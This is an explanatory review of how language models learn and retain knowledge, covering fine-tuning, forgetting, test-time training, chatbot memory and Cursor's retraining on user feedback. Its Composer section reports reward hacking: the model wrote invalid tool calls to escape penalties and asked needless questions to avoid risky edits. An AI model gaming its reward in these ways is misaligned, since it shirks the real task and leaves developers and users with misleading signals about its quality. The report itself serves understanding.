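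Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether the successful models stored each fact once, in a form that could be used in both directions. They compared the activations just before the answer for 20 facts and their reversals. A fact and its reversal were far apart, and a simple classifier often couldn't tell such a pair from two different facts. They conclude that the models had stored two separate entries for each fact. Some distance is expected, because the model is about to produce a different answer in each case. Their test also covers only linear relationships between the activations.

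The results fit together if the loss explains why a model doesn't store the reverse direction of a fact, and binding explains why it fails to learn a general rule from other facts. One would expect a model that represents a name differently when reading and writing it to store two entries for one fact. The remaining conflict is that next-token training failed on the 200 sequences missing from the training data in Coda-Forno and colleagues' simplest dataset, even though the other 39,800 were included. Wang and Sun got a better result, which could be because they used more entities or because they trained for three million steps.

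### What new training overwrites

Fine-tuning can also cause catastrophic forgetting, because nothing in the loss on the new data protects older abilities that depend on the same weights. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measures forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on $M$ other tasks:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\text{accuracy}_j^{\text{before}}-\text{accuracy}_j^{\text{after}}\right)$$

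*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model trained on 1,000 trivia facts. At low learning rates, the scores stayed around 0.36 on the new facts and 0.14 on a different set of questions. At the best rate for learning the facts, full fine-tuning raised the score on the facts to 0.65 but lowered the score on the other questions to 0.01. LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights, scored 0.58 on the facts and 0.09 on the other questions. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports little forgetting with another approach, which adds memory layers and updates only a few of their slots.

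Researchers disagree about how much the source of the training text matters. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers somebody else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own. *Retaining by Doing* and *RL's Razor* (2025) both found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* links forgetting to how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning taught a small Qwen model the new task faster but disrupted more of its existing attention heads.

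*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that uses the prompt to train the weights. The model answers a request without an example. A copy of the model, with a worked example in its prompt, then assigns a probability to each token of that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the model learns to answer as if it had the example in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

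Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the difference came from the choice of training settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks and tested nine older abilities, including coding, maths and refusing harmful requests. For each method they chose the settings with the best sum of new and old scores. The results, in percentage points, were:

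| New task | Supervised: gain, drop | Self-distillation: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6, 1.4 | 37.0, 3.2 |
| Choosing software tools | 28.5, 2.7 | 28.5, 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3, 9.9 | 26.7, 5.4 |

Choosing the chemistry settings by the new score alone gave supervised fine-tuning another 2.2 points but increased the drop from 1.4 to 8.5. Lower learning rates, often with smaller batches of examples, gave most of the benefit with far less damage.

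These results show that a comparison at one learning rate can be misleading. But self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam and tolerated a wider range of learning rates, so the results don't show that the method is irrelevant. *RL's Razor* compared dozens of settings for each method, which makes poor tuning a less convincing explanation for its result.

Joshi and colleagues found that most of the measured forgetting came from tasks in which the model had to write something, such as code or a maths solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. In some cases, then, the model may still have known the material but become worse at producing an answer in the right form.

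### Choosing where to put a fact

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the prompt when there is room. If all the material fits in the context window, fine-tuning can do better only to the extent that the model fails to use what is in the prompt. Fine-tuning is sure to do better only when some of the material doesn't fit. By this reasoning, the model in Lampinen and colleagues' tests must have used its long prompt poorly when fine-tuning with added inferences gave better results.

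How a model uses a fact it was trained on also depends on the form of the training. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) finds that the forms of request a model has already seen affect how it later retrieves new facts.

Suppose a company's staff directory lists Priya Nair as manager of the Leeds warehouse. With the directory in its prompt, a model can be used to find out who runs the warehouse, what Nair does, or which managers work in the north of England. But the company has to supply the directory again in the next conversation. If the company fine-tunes the model on the directory instead, the fact is available in every conversation, though perhaps only to users who ask about Nair by name. When she changes jobs, the company has to train the model again and check what else the retraining has degraded.

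## Updating weights while reading a document

In test-time training, a model takes gradient steps on a text while reading it, so some of its weights change during use. By contrast, a company that fine-tunes a model on its staff directory does so beforehand, in a separate training run. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use test-time training to let a model benefit from a long document without storing keys and values for all of it. The document supplies the correct next token at every position, so the model can compute a gradient as in training. The computer makes and stores these weight changes, whereas implicit weight changes are a way of describing how context affects a frozen model.

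### A model that sees one token

Tandon and colleagues introduce their method, TTT-E2E, with a toy transformer that has no attention layers, so it predicts the next token from the current token alone. If "Ms Okafor" appears in a text and "Ms" appears again later, the model cannot look back for the name.

Test-time training gives it a memory. At each token $x_t$ of the text, the model predicts $x_t$ from $x_{t-1}$, and the software then takes a gradient step on the error:

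$$\ell_t(W)=-\log p(x_t\mid x_{t-1};W),\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

The step after "Ms Okafor" makes "Okafor" more probable after "Ms". Suppose the model kept a separate score for each pair of tokens and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If "Okafor" had a probability of 1 per cent after "Ms", a step with a learning rate of 1 would add 0.99 to its score, which would raise the probability to about 2.6 per cent. In a real MLP, many pairs of tokens depend on the same weights, so the step also affects other predictions. Reading a contract might make legal vocabulary more probable in general.

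Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so $W_t$ depends on all the text up to that point. The model still receives only one token at a time, but it processes that token with weights that earlier tokens have changed.

### Training for the loss after the update

The starting weights $W_0$ come from ordinary training on many texts, and their quality depends on what that training minimises. Tandon and colleagues compare two objectives for a text of $T$ tokens:

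$$\mathcal{L}(W_0)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}}(W_0)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_0)$$

The second objective, used in standard pretraining, measures every error with the starting weights. Dynamic evaluation, an older technique, pretrains a model this way and adds the updates on each text only once the model is in use. TTT-E2E uses the first objective, which measures each error with the weights the model will have at that point in the text. Training therefore runs the updates on each text (the inner loop) and then adjusts $W_0$ to lower the resulting loss (the outer loop). This requires differentiating through the inner loop's gradient steps.

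A model with two weights shows why the difference matters. Its prediction is the product $ab$, and its loss is half the squared error. The right answer is always 1 in half of the documents and always −1 in the rest, so the best fixed prediction is 0. The starting points $a=0, b=0$ and $a=0, b=1$ both predict 0, so standard pretraining favours neither. If the model starts at $a=0, b=0$, every gradient is zero and the weights never change. If it starts at $a=0, b=1$, one step with a learning rate of 1 sets $a$ to the right answer for the document and every later prediction is correct, so the first objective favours this starting point.

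Tandon and colleagues tested the toy models on texts of 128 tokens. A model with standard pretraining that updated its weights while reading did only slightly better than a model with no memory. With TTT-E2E, the same architecture did almost as well as a transformer with full attention (attention to all earlier tokens).

### The full design

Updating after every token is slow, because each step must wait for the previous one, and unstable, because a single odd token can produce a huge gradient. The full method instead averages the gradient over batches of about 1,000 tokens and takes one step per batch, or about 128 steps for a text of 128,000 tokens. But the weights stay the same within a batch, so without attention the model would again see only the current token until the next update. Tandon and colleagues therefore restored the attention layers and limited them to the most recent 8,000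 tokens.

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Attention to the last 8,000 tokens | Covers recent text, including text not yet used for an update |
| One step per 1,000 tokens | Larger batches raised the loss; smaller ones were unstable and used the hardware poorly |
| Updates to MLP layers only | Updating attention, embedding or normalisation layers made the outer training unstable |
| Updates in the last quarter of the blocks | In a 24-block model, updating 1 or 3 was too few for long texts, and updating 12 was hardly better than 6 |
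| A second, fixed MLP in each updated block | Keeps a copy of pretrained knowledge that the updates cannot overwrite |

To keep the comparison fair, they made all the MLPs smaller, so the total number of weights matched that of an ordinary transformer.

The model also updates its weights on its own output each time it has written another full batch, which could reinforce its mistakes. In a limited test, the researchers had 3-billion-weight models continue passages from books for 8,000 tokens, then used Qwen3-8B's loss to measure how predictable the resulting text was. Text from TTT-E2E had a lower loss than text from the full-attention model, and the roughly 20 samples the researchers read looked reasonable.

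### Good predictions without exact recall

The main experiments used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens of text, and measured next-token loss on books. TTT-E2E's loss was lower than full attention's by the same small margin at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two designs that compress earlier text into a state of fixed size, fell behind full attention as the texts got longer. TTT-E2E processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention, because its computation per token does not grow with the length of the text.

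Most of TTT-E2E's advantage in average loss comes from tokens near the start of a text, and it is present even before the first update, when the two models perform exactly the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because TTT-E2E's starting weights only need to suit the first batch, while a fixed model's weights must suit every position. The lower average loss therefore doesn't mean that the updated weights retain more than attention can. Near the end of a long text, the two models' losses are almost equal, even though TTT-E2E can attend to only the last 8,000 tokens.

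The updates themselves lower the loss. In a smaller model with 760 million weights, tested on 8,000 tokens, the modified architecture had a loss of 2.825 with the updates switched off and 2.805 with them on. Full attention had a loss of 2.827.

Exact recall is another matter. Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in unrelated text and asked the 3-billion-weight models to repeat it:

| Length of text | Full attention | Attention to last 8,000 tokens, no updates | TTT-E2E | Share of text within the last 8,000 tokens |
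|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 7% | 6% | 6% |

The TTT-E2E scores almost exactly match the last column, which is simple division. Assuming the passkey is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, this suggests that the model finds it only when attention can still reach it, and that the updated weights don't help. Two harder versions of the test, with other hidden strings, gave a similar pattern.

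Tandon and colleagues attribute the result to compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant. For the model with 760 million weights, full attention over a text of 128,000 tokens would require a KV cache of more than nine billion numbers. TTT-E2E instead updates 88 million weights and caches only the last 8,000 tokens. A random string also has little influence on an update averaged across 1,000 tokens, and remembering it rarely helps to predict the rest of a book.

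The method has not been shown to work at the scale of commercial models. Its advantage over full attention shrank as models grew to 760 million weights, then roughly levelled off. Training is also 3.4 times slower than with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the pretraining. Tandon and colleagues expect that starting from an existing transformer would avoid much of this extra training time, but they leave that to later work.

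### Attention as a form of fast weights

TTT-E2E belongs to a family of designs in which slow weights, set by training, determine how the fast weights change with each input. The idea dates from the 1980s. Many recent versions give each layer a small memory of its own, with a loss that rewards it for producing a token's value $v_t$ when it receives the token's key $k_t$. If the memory is a single matrix $W$, a gradient step on half the squared error is

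$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\eta\,(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

This is the update rule of DeltaNet. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. If the gradient is always taken at the starting weights, and these are zero, this difference reduces to $v_t$. The memory then adds up $v_t k_t^{\top}$, which is linear attention, the mechanism that can fit a line to examples.

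Ordinary attention stores every key-value pair instead of a matrix, and it outputs a weighted average of the values. Statisticians call this a kernel estimator, a way of predicting from examples without fitting any parameters. Tandon and colleagues therefore count ordinary attention as another special case of test-time training.

The three rules behave differently when a fact changes. Suppose a text pairs the same key with the value 3 and later with 5, the key has length 1, and $\eta$ is 1. When queried with that key, linear attention returns the sum, 8. DeltaNet first stores 3, then adds the difference between 5 and 3, and returns 5. One head of ordinary attention returns the average, 4, unless information about position makes the later key a better match.

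TTT-E2E can also be derived from this family. Tandon and colleagues started with a 760-million-weight model whose layers each had their own memory and loss, and replaced those losses with the single next-token loss at the model's output. The loss on 8,000-token texts fell from 2.819 to 2.806. They then updated fewer but larger MLPs. This hardly changed the loss at that length, but it gave the model five times as much fast memory and halved the time it took to read a prompt.

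Google's Titans design, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) introduced in *Titans*, combines attention to recent text with a memory network that also updates during use:

$$M_t=\alpha_t M_{t-1}+S_t,\qquad S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t)$$

The gradient measures surprise, since it is large when the memory predicts a token badly. The term $S_{t-1}$ carries some of that surprise forward, so the memory also stores what follows a surprising passage. The factor $\alpha_t$ lets old content fade. The model computes all three coefficients from the current token.

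According to the Titans paper, the design can handle more than two million tokens and finds hidden sentences better than the models it was compared with. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and vague design details made the results hard to reproduce. Tandon and colleagues did not test Titans, but a related design in their experiments found the passkey in only 1 per cent of 128,000-token texts.

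### Adding updates to existing models

Training a new model for test-time updates is expensive. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, instead adapt models that already exist. They use the last matrix of selected MLPs as fast weights and leave the attention layers alone. If $z_t$ is the expanded vector inside the MLP at token $t$, each chunk of text changes the matrix by

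$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\sum_{t}\hat v_t z_t^{\top}$$

Here $\hat v_t$ is a learned combination of the embeddings of nearby tokens, chosen to contain information about what comes next. The rule adds new associations, as linear attention does, and needs no backward pass through the network.

The model still needs further training to make use of these changes. Feng and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion tokens each, one with the updates and one without. On RULER, a set of artificial tests for long texts, the copy with updates scored 78.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3 per cent for the other copy, and 77.0 per cent at 128,000, compared with 74.8 per cent. Both copies kept full attention, so the fast weights supplemented the KV cache rather than replacing it.

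*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) introduces TTT-NTP, a method that changes the same matrix but stores the layer's own vector at the next token, which reflects both that token and its context. After the model reads the prompt, the software uses regression on at most the last 8,192 tokens to fit a single change to the matrix. The model then writes its answer.

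On RULER texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, TTT-NTP raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 55.8 to 59.7 per cent. On LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about real documents, accuracy rose from 25.6 to 31.2 per cent, or 12 more correct answers out of 215. The original score was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

Performance depends on how the weights are changed. When Ouyang and colleagues applied the simple additive rule once to the whole prompt, the RULER score fell to 12.6 per cent because the most frequent patterns in the text dominated the change. The regression corrects for how often each pattern occurs.

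In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, all four models scored lower with In-Place TTT than in their original form. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.8 per cent with it, but only 49.9 per cent after the same extra training without any updates, so the updates did not cause the fall. The other three models scored up to two points lower with In-Place TTT than with extra training alone. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 2 billion tokens of extra training, far less than Feng and colleagues, and this may have been too little for the models to adapt to the updates. The two papers' results therefore conflict less directly than they appear to, but they do show that the benefit of In-Place TTT depends on the training.

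Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, found another weakness in In-Place TTT. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about long chat histories, where the answer is usually in a small part of the text. The original model got 33.4 per cent right, and In-Place TTT got 33.6 per cent. Strengthening the updates from chunks known to contain the answers raised accuracy to as much as 37.8 per cent, while strengthening the updates from the other chunks lowered it to 29.6 per cent.

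In practice, the location of the answer is unknown, so Select-TTT estimates each chunk's relevance from how probable the words of the question are, given the model's activations on that chunk. It then scales the updates accordingly. This raised accuracy to 37.4 per cent. The estimate is rough, since with chunks of 2,048 tokens, the top-ranked chunk contained the answer for only 20 per cent of questions. The method also needs the question before it updates the weights, so it cannot prepare a document for unknown future questions.

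### Training a memory to keep old facts

Next-token training trains a memory to keep whatever helps predict the text that follows. An agent in a text adventure might read that a key is in the pantry and later that somebody has moved it to the bedroom. If the next several thousand tokens don't mention the key, forgetting its location doesn't increase the training loss on them.

Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, add questions about such facts to the training. Each question comes at least 4,096 tokens and 16 changes to the simulated world after the model reads the relevant fact. Some facts stay the same in the meantime. Others had changed earlier, and for those the model must give the latest value. The software asks each question in a separate copy of the run, then discards the copy so the answer can't leak into the main text.

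Kim and Kothari tested this on LaCT, a design that updates its fast weights in large chunks. On BABILong, a set of simple reasoning questions buried in irrelevant text, LaCT got 31.1 per cent right, compared with 25.6 per cent after the same kind of training without questions. DeltaNet improved by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. Kim and Kothari acknowledge that the gain might come from practice at answering questions, not from the delay. A control with immediate questions would help separate these explanations.

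### How long the updates last

All of these methods change numbers in response to a document, but most of the changes disappear soon afterwards:

| Method | What changes during use | How long the changes last |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | One text; the next starts from the same trained weights |
| In-Place TTT | The last matrix of selected MLPs | One document; the software then resets the matrix |
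| TTT-NTP | The same matrix | One answer; the software then restores the original |
| Select-TTT | The same matrix | Presumably one question, since the strength of each update depends on the question |
| Delayed Supervision | The fast weights of LaCT or the state of DeltaNet | One sequence; the slow weights stay fixed |
| Titans | A separate memory network | Until the software clears the memory |
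| Hope (Nested Learning) | Parts of the network, at different rates | Longer for the slower parts, by design |

This makes it hard to separate computing from learning. Suppose TTT-E2E reads a long report, and the software deletes the text but keeps the updated MLPs. The model can still predict the report's later chapters better than before, so in that sense it has learned from the text. If the software also resets the MLPs, the improvement disappears. Processing the report again from the same starting weights can rebuild the updated MLPs, just as reprocessing a text can rebuild a KV cache.

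If only weight updates count as learning, the definition includes a DeltaNet layer, which stores keys and values in a matrix, but excludes an attention layer that stores the same pairs in a cache. Yet calling the matrix "weights" or a "state" is largely a matter of convention. It is more informative to ask how long a change lasts and what else it affects. In *ATLAS*, a later Google paper on memory modules, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "test time memorization" because normally no skill carries over once the memory is cleared. Tandon and colleagues object to treating test-time training as memorisation. Their results give some support to both views, because TTT-E2E gets better at predicting a book as a whole while forgetting its exact strings, but starts each book from the same weights.

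Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, replace the division between learning and use with a range of update rates. In their view, a transformer has only the two extremes, because attention responds to every token and the MLPs never change after training. They compare this to a form of amnesia in which a person keeps old memories and can follow the present but cannot form new lasting ones. They also describe pretraining as in-context learning with the entire training set as the context. Their Hope model adds MLPs that update at different rates between the two extremes. The faster ones adapt to the current text, while the slower ones are meant to hold knowledge for longer and help restore what the faster ones lose.

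Hope had a lower next-token loss than a standard transformer and did better on common-sense questions, according to IBM's publication IBM Think. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the publication that the results do not solve forgetting. He also warned that a model whose weights keep changing could behave differently for different users, which would make its consistency and security harder to guarantee. Resetting the weights after each document avoids that problem, but the model then loses whatever it gained from reading the document.

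## Learning from users through stored notes and retraining

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude store notes about each user as text, and software adds some of these notes to prompts in later conversations. The code editor Cursor instead retrains its models on how programmers respond to their output and releases new weights within hours. A note affects one user and does not change the weights, whereas retraining changes the model for everyone who uses it.

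### What ChatGPT and Claude store

When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of "saved memories" that it added to during conversations, usually only after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, these notes often went out of date. In 2025, the company added a background process it calls dreaming, which reviews past chats and writes up what seems useful without the user having to ask. The 2026 version also revises old notes, for example by changing a note about a planned July trip to say that the trip took place.

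According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's stored information only when this is likely to improve the reply. It may draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary leaves out some details. A list of sources may appear below a reply, though it may not show everything that influenced the reply.

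Claude saves notes by topic during a chat so that it can use them in the next one. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* contrasts this with an older version that summarised a user's chats every 24 hours. Users can open each topic in the settings and edit or delete it. On paid plans, they can also ask Claude to search old chats, and the search appears in the conversation.

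By default, Claude does not save notes about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, but users might choose to include some of this information. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy. Claude never saves certain other information, such as government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks.

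Deleting a chat doesn't delete the related notes in Claude or the saved memories in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the information less likely to come up but doesn't delete its source. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any file that contains it, and disconnect any app that holds it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

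### One preference, a week later

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe and mentions being vegetarian. That message stays in the context window for the rest of the chat. If memory is on, the background process may also store a note such as "The user is vegetarian".

The following Monday, the user opens a new chat and asks for a week of packed lunches. The new context window starts with nothing from the old chat. According to OpenAI, if the system treats the diet as relevant, it adds the note about it to the new conversation, much as it adds custom instructions that users write. With the note in the context, "chickpeas" becomes more probable than "chicken".

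ChatGPT may suggest chicken to a vegetarian user if the system never stored the preference, didn't retrieve it, or retrieved it but the model didn't follow it. OpenAI tests the end result, for example by checking whether meal suggestions suit a vegetarian. By OpenAI's own measure, ChatGPT followed preferences 71.3 per cent of the time in 2026, up from 55.3 per cent in 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Recall of facts rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent. More than a quarter of the preference tests still failed, and the scores don't show at which step they failed.

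The sentence about being vegetarian could also affect the weights of a later model, because OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. As the name suggests, this training is meant to improve the model for all users, so this user would still need the stored note to get answers that fit their diet.

### Training on accepted and rejected code

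Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the edit as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company uses records of which suggestions people accept and reject. Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so these records accumulate quickly.

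Their simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 60 per cent chance of being accepted therefore earns 0.35 on average, while one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. The model gets the most reward by making no suggestion whenever the chance is below 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the length of the edit and for suggestions elsewhere in the code.

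Training then uses the policy gradient, which estimates how each weight affects the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the model's action (a suggestion or nothing), $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that action. A step in this direction makes accepted suggestions more likely in similar code and rejected ones less likely.

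The formula requires actions chosen by the current model. After an update, the existing records come from the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new weights to users before it can collect data for the next step. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was correct.

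Cursor could have got a similar effect without retraining the main model. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a small separate model to score suggestions and hid those that scored below 15 per cent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain preferred to change the Tab model because it already had a detailed representation of the code.

### When the reward can be gamed

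In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results haven't seriously declined. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the full cycle takes about five hours.

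In comparative tests with real users, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Response time fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains in quality are small, and the post gives no margins of error. But whether an edit remains in the code is a better measure of its usefulness than whether someone accepted it.

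Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One was to write invalid tool calls, which are the formatted requests a model makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model got no penalty if it wrote one on a task it was likely to fail. Training made such calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

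In the second case, part of the reward depended on the code that Composer wrote, so Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Clarifying questions are sometimes useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of replies with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect with real users than in simulated training, because users who are trying to get work done will complain. That seems right for broken tool calls, but a change that users like at first and that causes bugs months later would be harder to catch in a five-hour cycle.

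### Speed, reach and deletion

| | Notes in ChatGPT and Claude | Retraining at Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an effect | Claude can use a note in the next conversation | 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab in 2025, about five hours for Composer |
| Who is affected | One user, sometimes within a single project | Everyone who receives the new model |
| What it suits | Facts and preferences that fit in a sentence | Habits that show up across many users |
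| How to undo it | Edit or delete the text, including any copies | Go back to older weights, losing later improvements too |
| Typical failures | Outdated, missing or irrelevant notes | Gaming of the reward, or damage to other abilities |

Retraining on feedback also gives users some influence over the model that others use. Transformer points out that if a model updated its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist. Cursor reduces this risk by using large batches and testing before release, but this also prevents the model from learning quickly from one person. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, so that each update would affect fewer users.

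Removing one fact from the weights is much harder than deleting a note. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested methods for doing this, known as unlearning, on Llama 3.1 8B. The most forceful method lowered the score on material the model was meant to forget from 49.8 to 27.0 per cent, but it also lowered the score on material the model was meant to keep from 50.2 to 34.4 per cent. A gentler method lowered the first score only to 43.5 per cent but kept the second at 48.7 per cent. Giving the models a persistent memory outside the weights restored access to some of the suppressed material.

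Stored text is easy to delete, but the software has to delete it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested several memory systems along with a plain model that kept the full conversation in its context. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the plain model scored 84.4 per cent for retaining information but only 26.8 per cent for forgetting it on request. The low forgetting score is unsurprising, because a request to forget adds a sentence to the context and leaves the original text in place.

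### Performance with and without the notes

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026) tested how much an agent's performance depends on its notes, using 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent controlled a body on a simulated island with cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions encouraged curiosity but set no task. Every hour, the software cleared the agent's context and reset the island. Only the agent's files carried over, including notes on past events, notes on general knowledge and any programs it had written.

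During the 30 hours, 12 of the agents recorded how to combine a jump with a move to get onto raised platforms. The remaining agent never reached one. One of the 12 also noted that cubes go much higher when thrown mid-jump, and recorded the heights at different speeds.

Cloos and colleagues then set four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better than new ones. When the researchers deleted the description of a technique from an agent's notes, the agent did worse on the goal that required that technique. Since the weights were the same throughout, the improvement depended on the files.

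Deleting a false belief from the notes improved performance. One agent had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, then discovered hours later that it could be placed higher up. Agents rarely deleted their notes, so such an error could mislead them for a long time.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared stored experience with weight updates on the same tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, attempted 109 tasks in four settings. The tasks within each setting shared something, such as a code repository or database. The model made 16 scored attempts at each task, then received feedback and made further, unscored attempts before moving on.

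In one condition, the software kept complete records of earlier attempts in the prompt, up to about 76,000 tokens. In another, it updated a LoRA adapter with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail with zero reward, the update has nothing to learn from. A third condition combined the two. The success rates below, in per cent, use the method of keeping records that had the highest average:

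| Setting | Neither | Records in the prompt | Weight updates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing issues in a code repository | 13.4 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through simulated apps | 57.7 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 58.1 |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |

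Each score comes from attempts made before the model had any feedback on that task, so the gains show that earlier tasks helped with later ones. Attempts also got shorter over the series when the model could read its records. Without those records, the model in the second column would score 28.8 per cent again, because its weights never changed. The third column's average of 37.0 per cent doesn't depend on records. The table can't show how the combined system would do without its records, because it trained with them in the prompt.

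When Mirtaheri and colleagues added weight updates with GRPO to the best records, the average rose by only 2.2 points, which is not much given the variation between runs. But in the database tasks, the model with records alone had increasingly submitted answers without first running a query, and the updates made it run one first more often again.

These results probably overstate how much a chatbot's notes would help. The model had at least 32 attempts at every task, each with automatic feedback, and it could read a full successful attempt rather than a short summary.

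Summaries can also lower performance. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that a model scored 17 to 38 points lower when it kept updating its lessons from past attempts in batches than when it wrote them from all the attempts at once. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which keeping recent history in the prompt did better than several purpose-built memory systems. ChatGPT's newer memory also keeps updating a summary, so it may have the same problem, although remembering a person's diet is simpler than drawing general lessons from experience.

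### Whether notes are enough

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that it would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed on Patel's podcast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer, which collected these statements, also quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects larger systems to eventually become indistinguishable from human learners without a special solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said that models could transform society even if nobody solved the problem.

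Part of the disagreement is over what counts as learning. Hou and colleagues count stored notes. If only weight changes count, Cursor's models learn from their users, but from users as a group and through a company's training system. Neither product learns both the facts and the skills of one particular job by doing it, as a new employee does.

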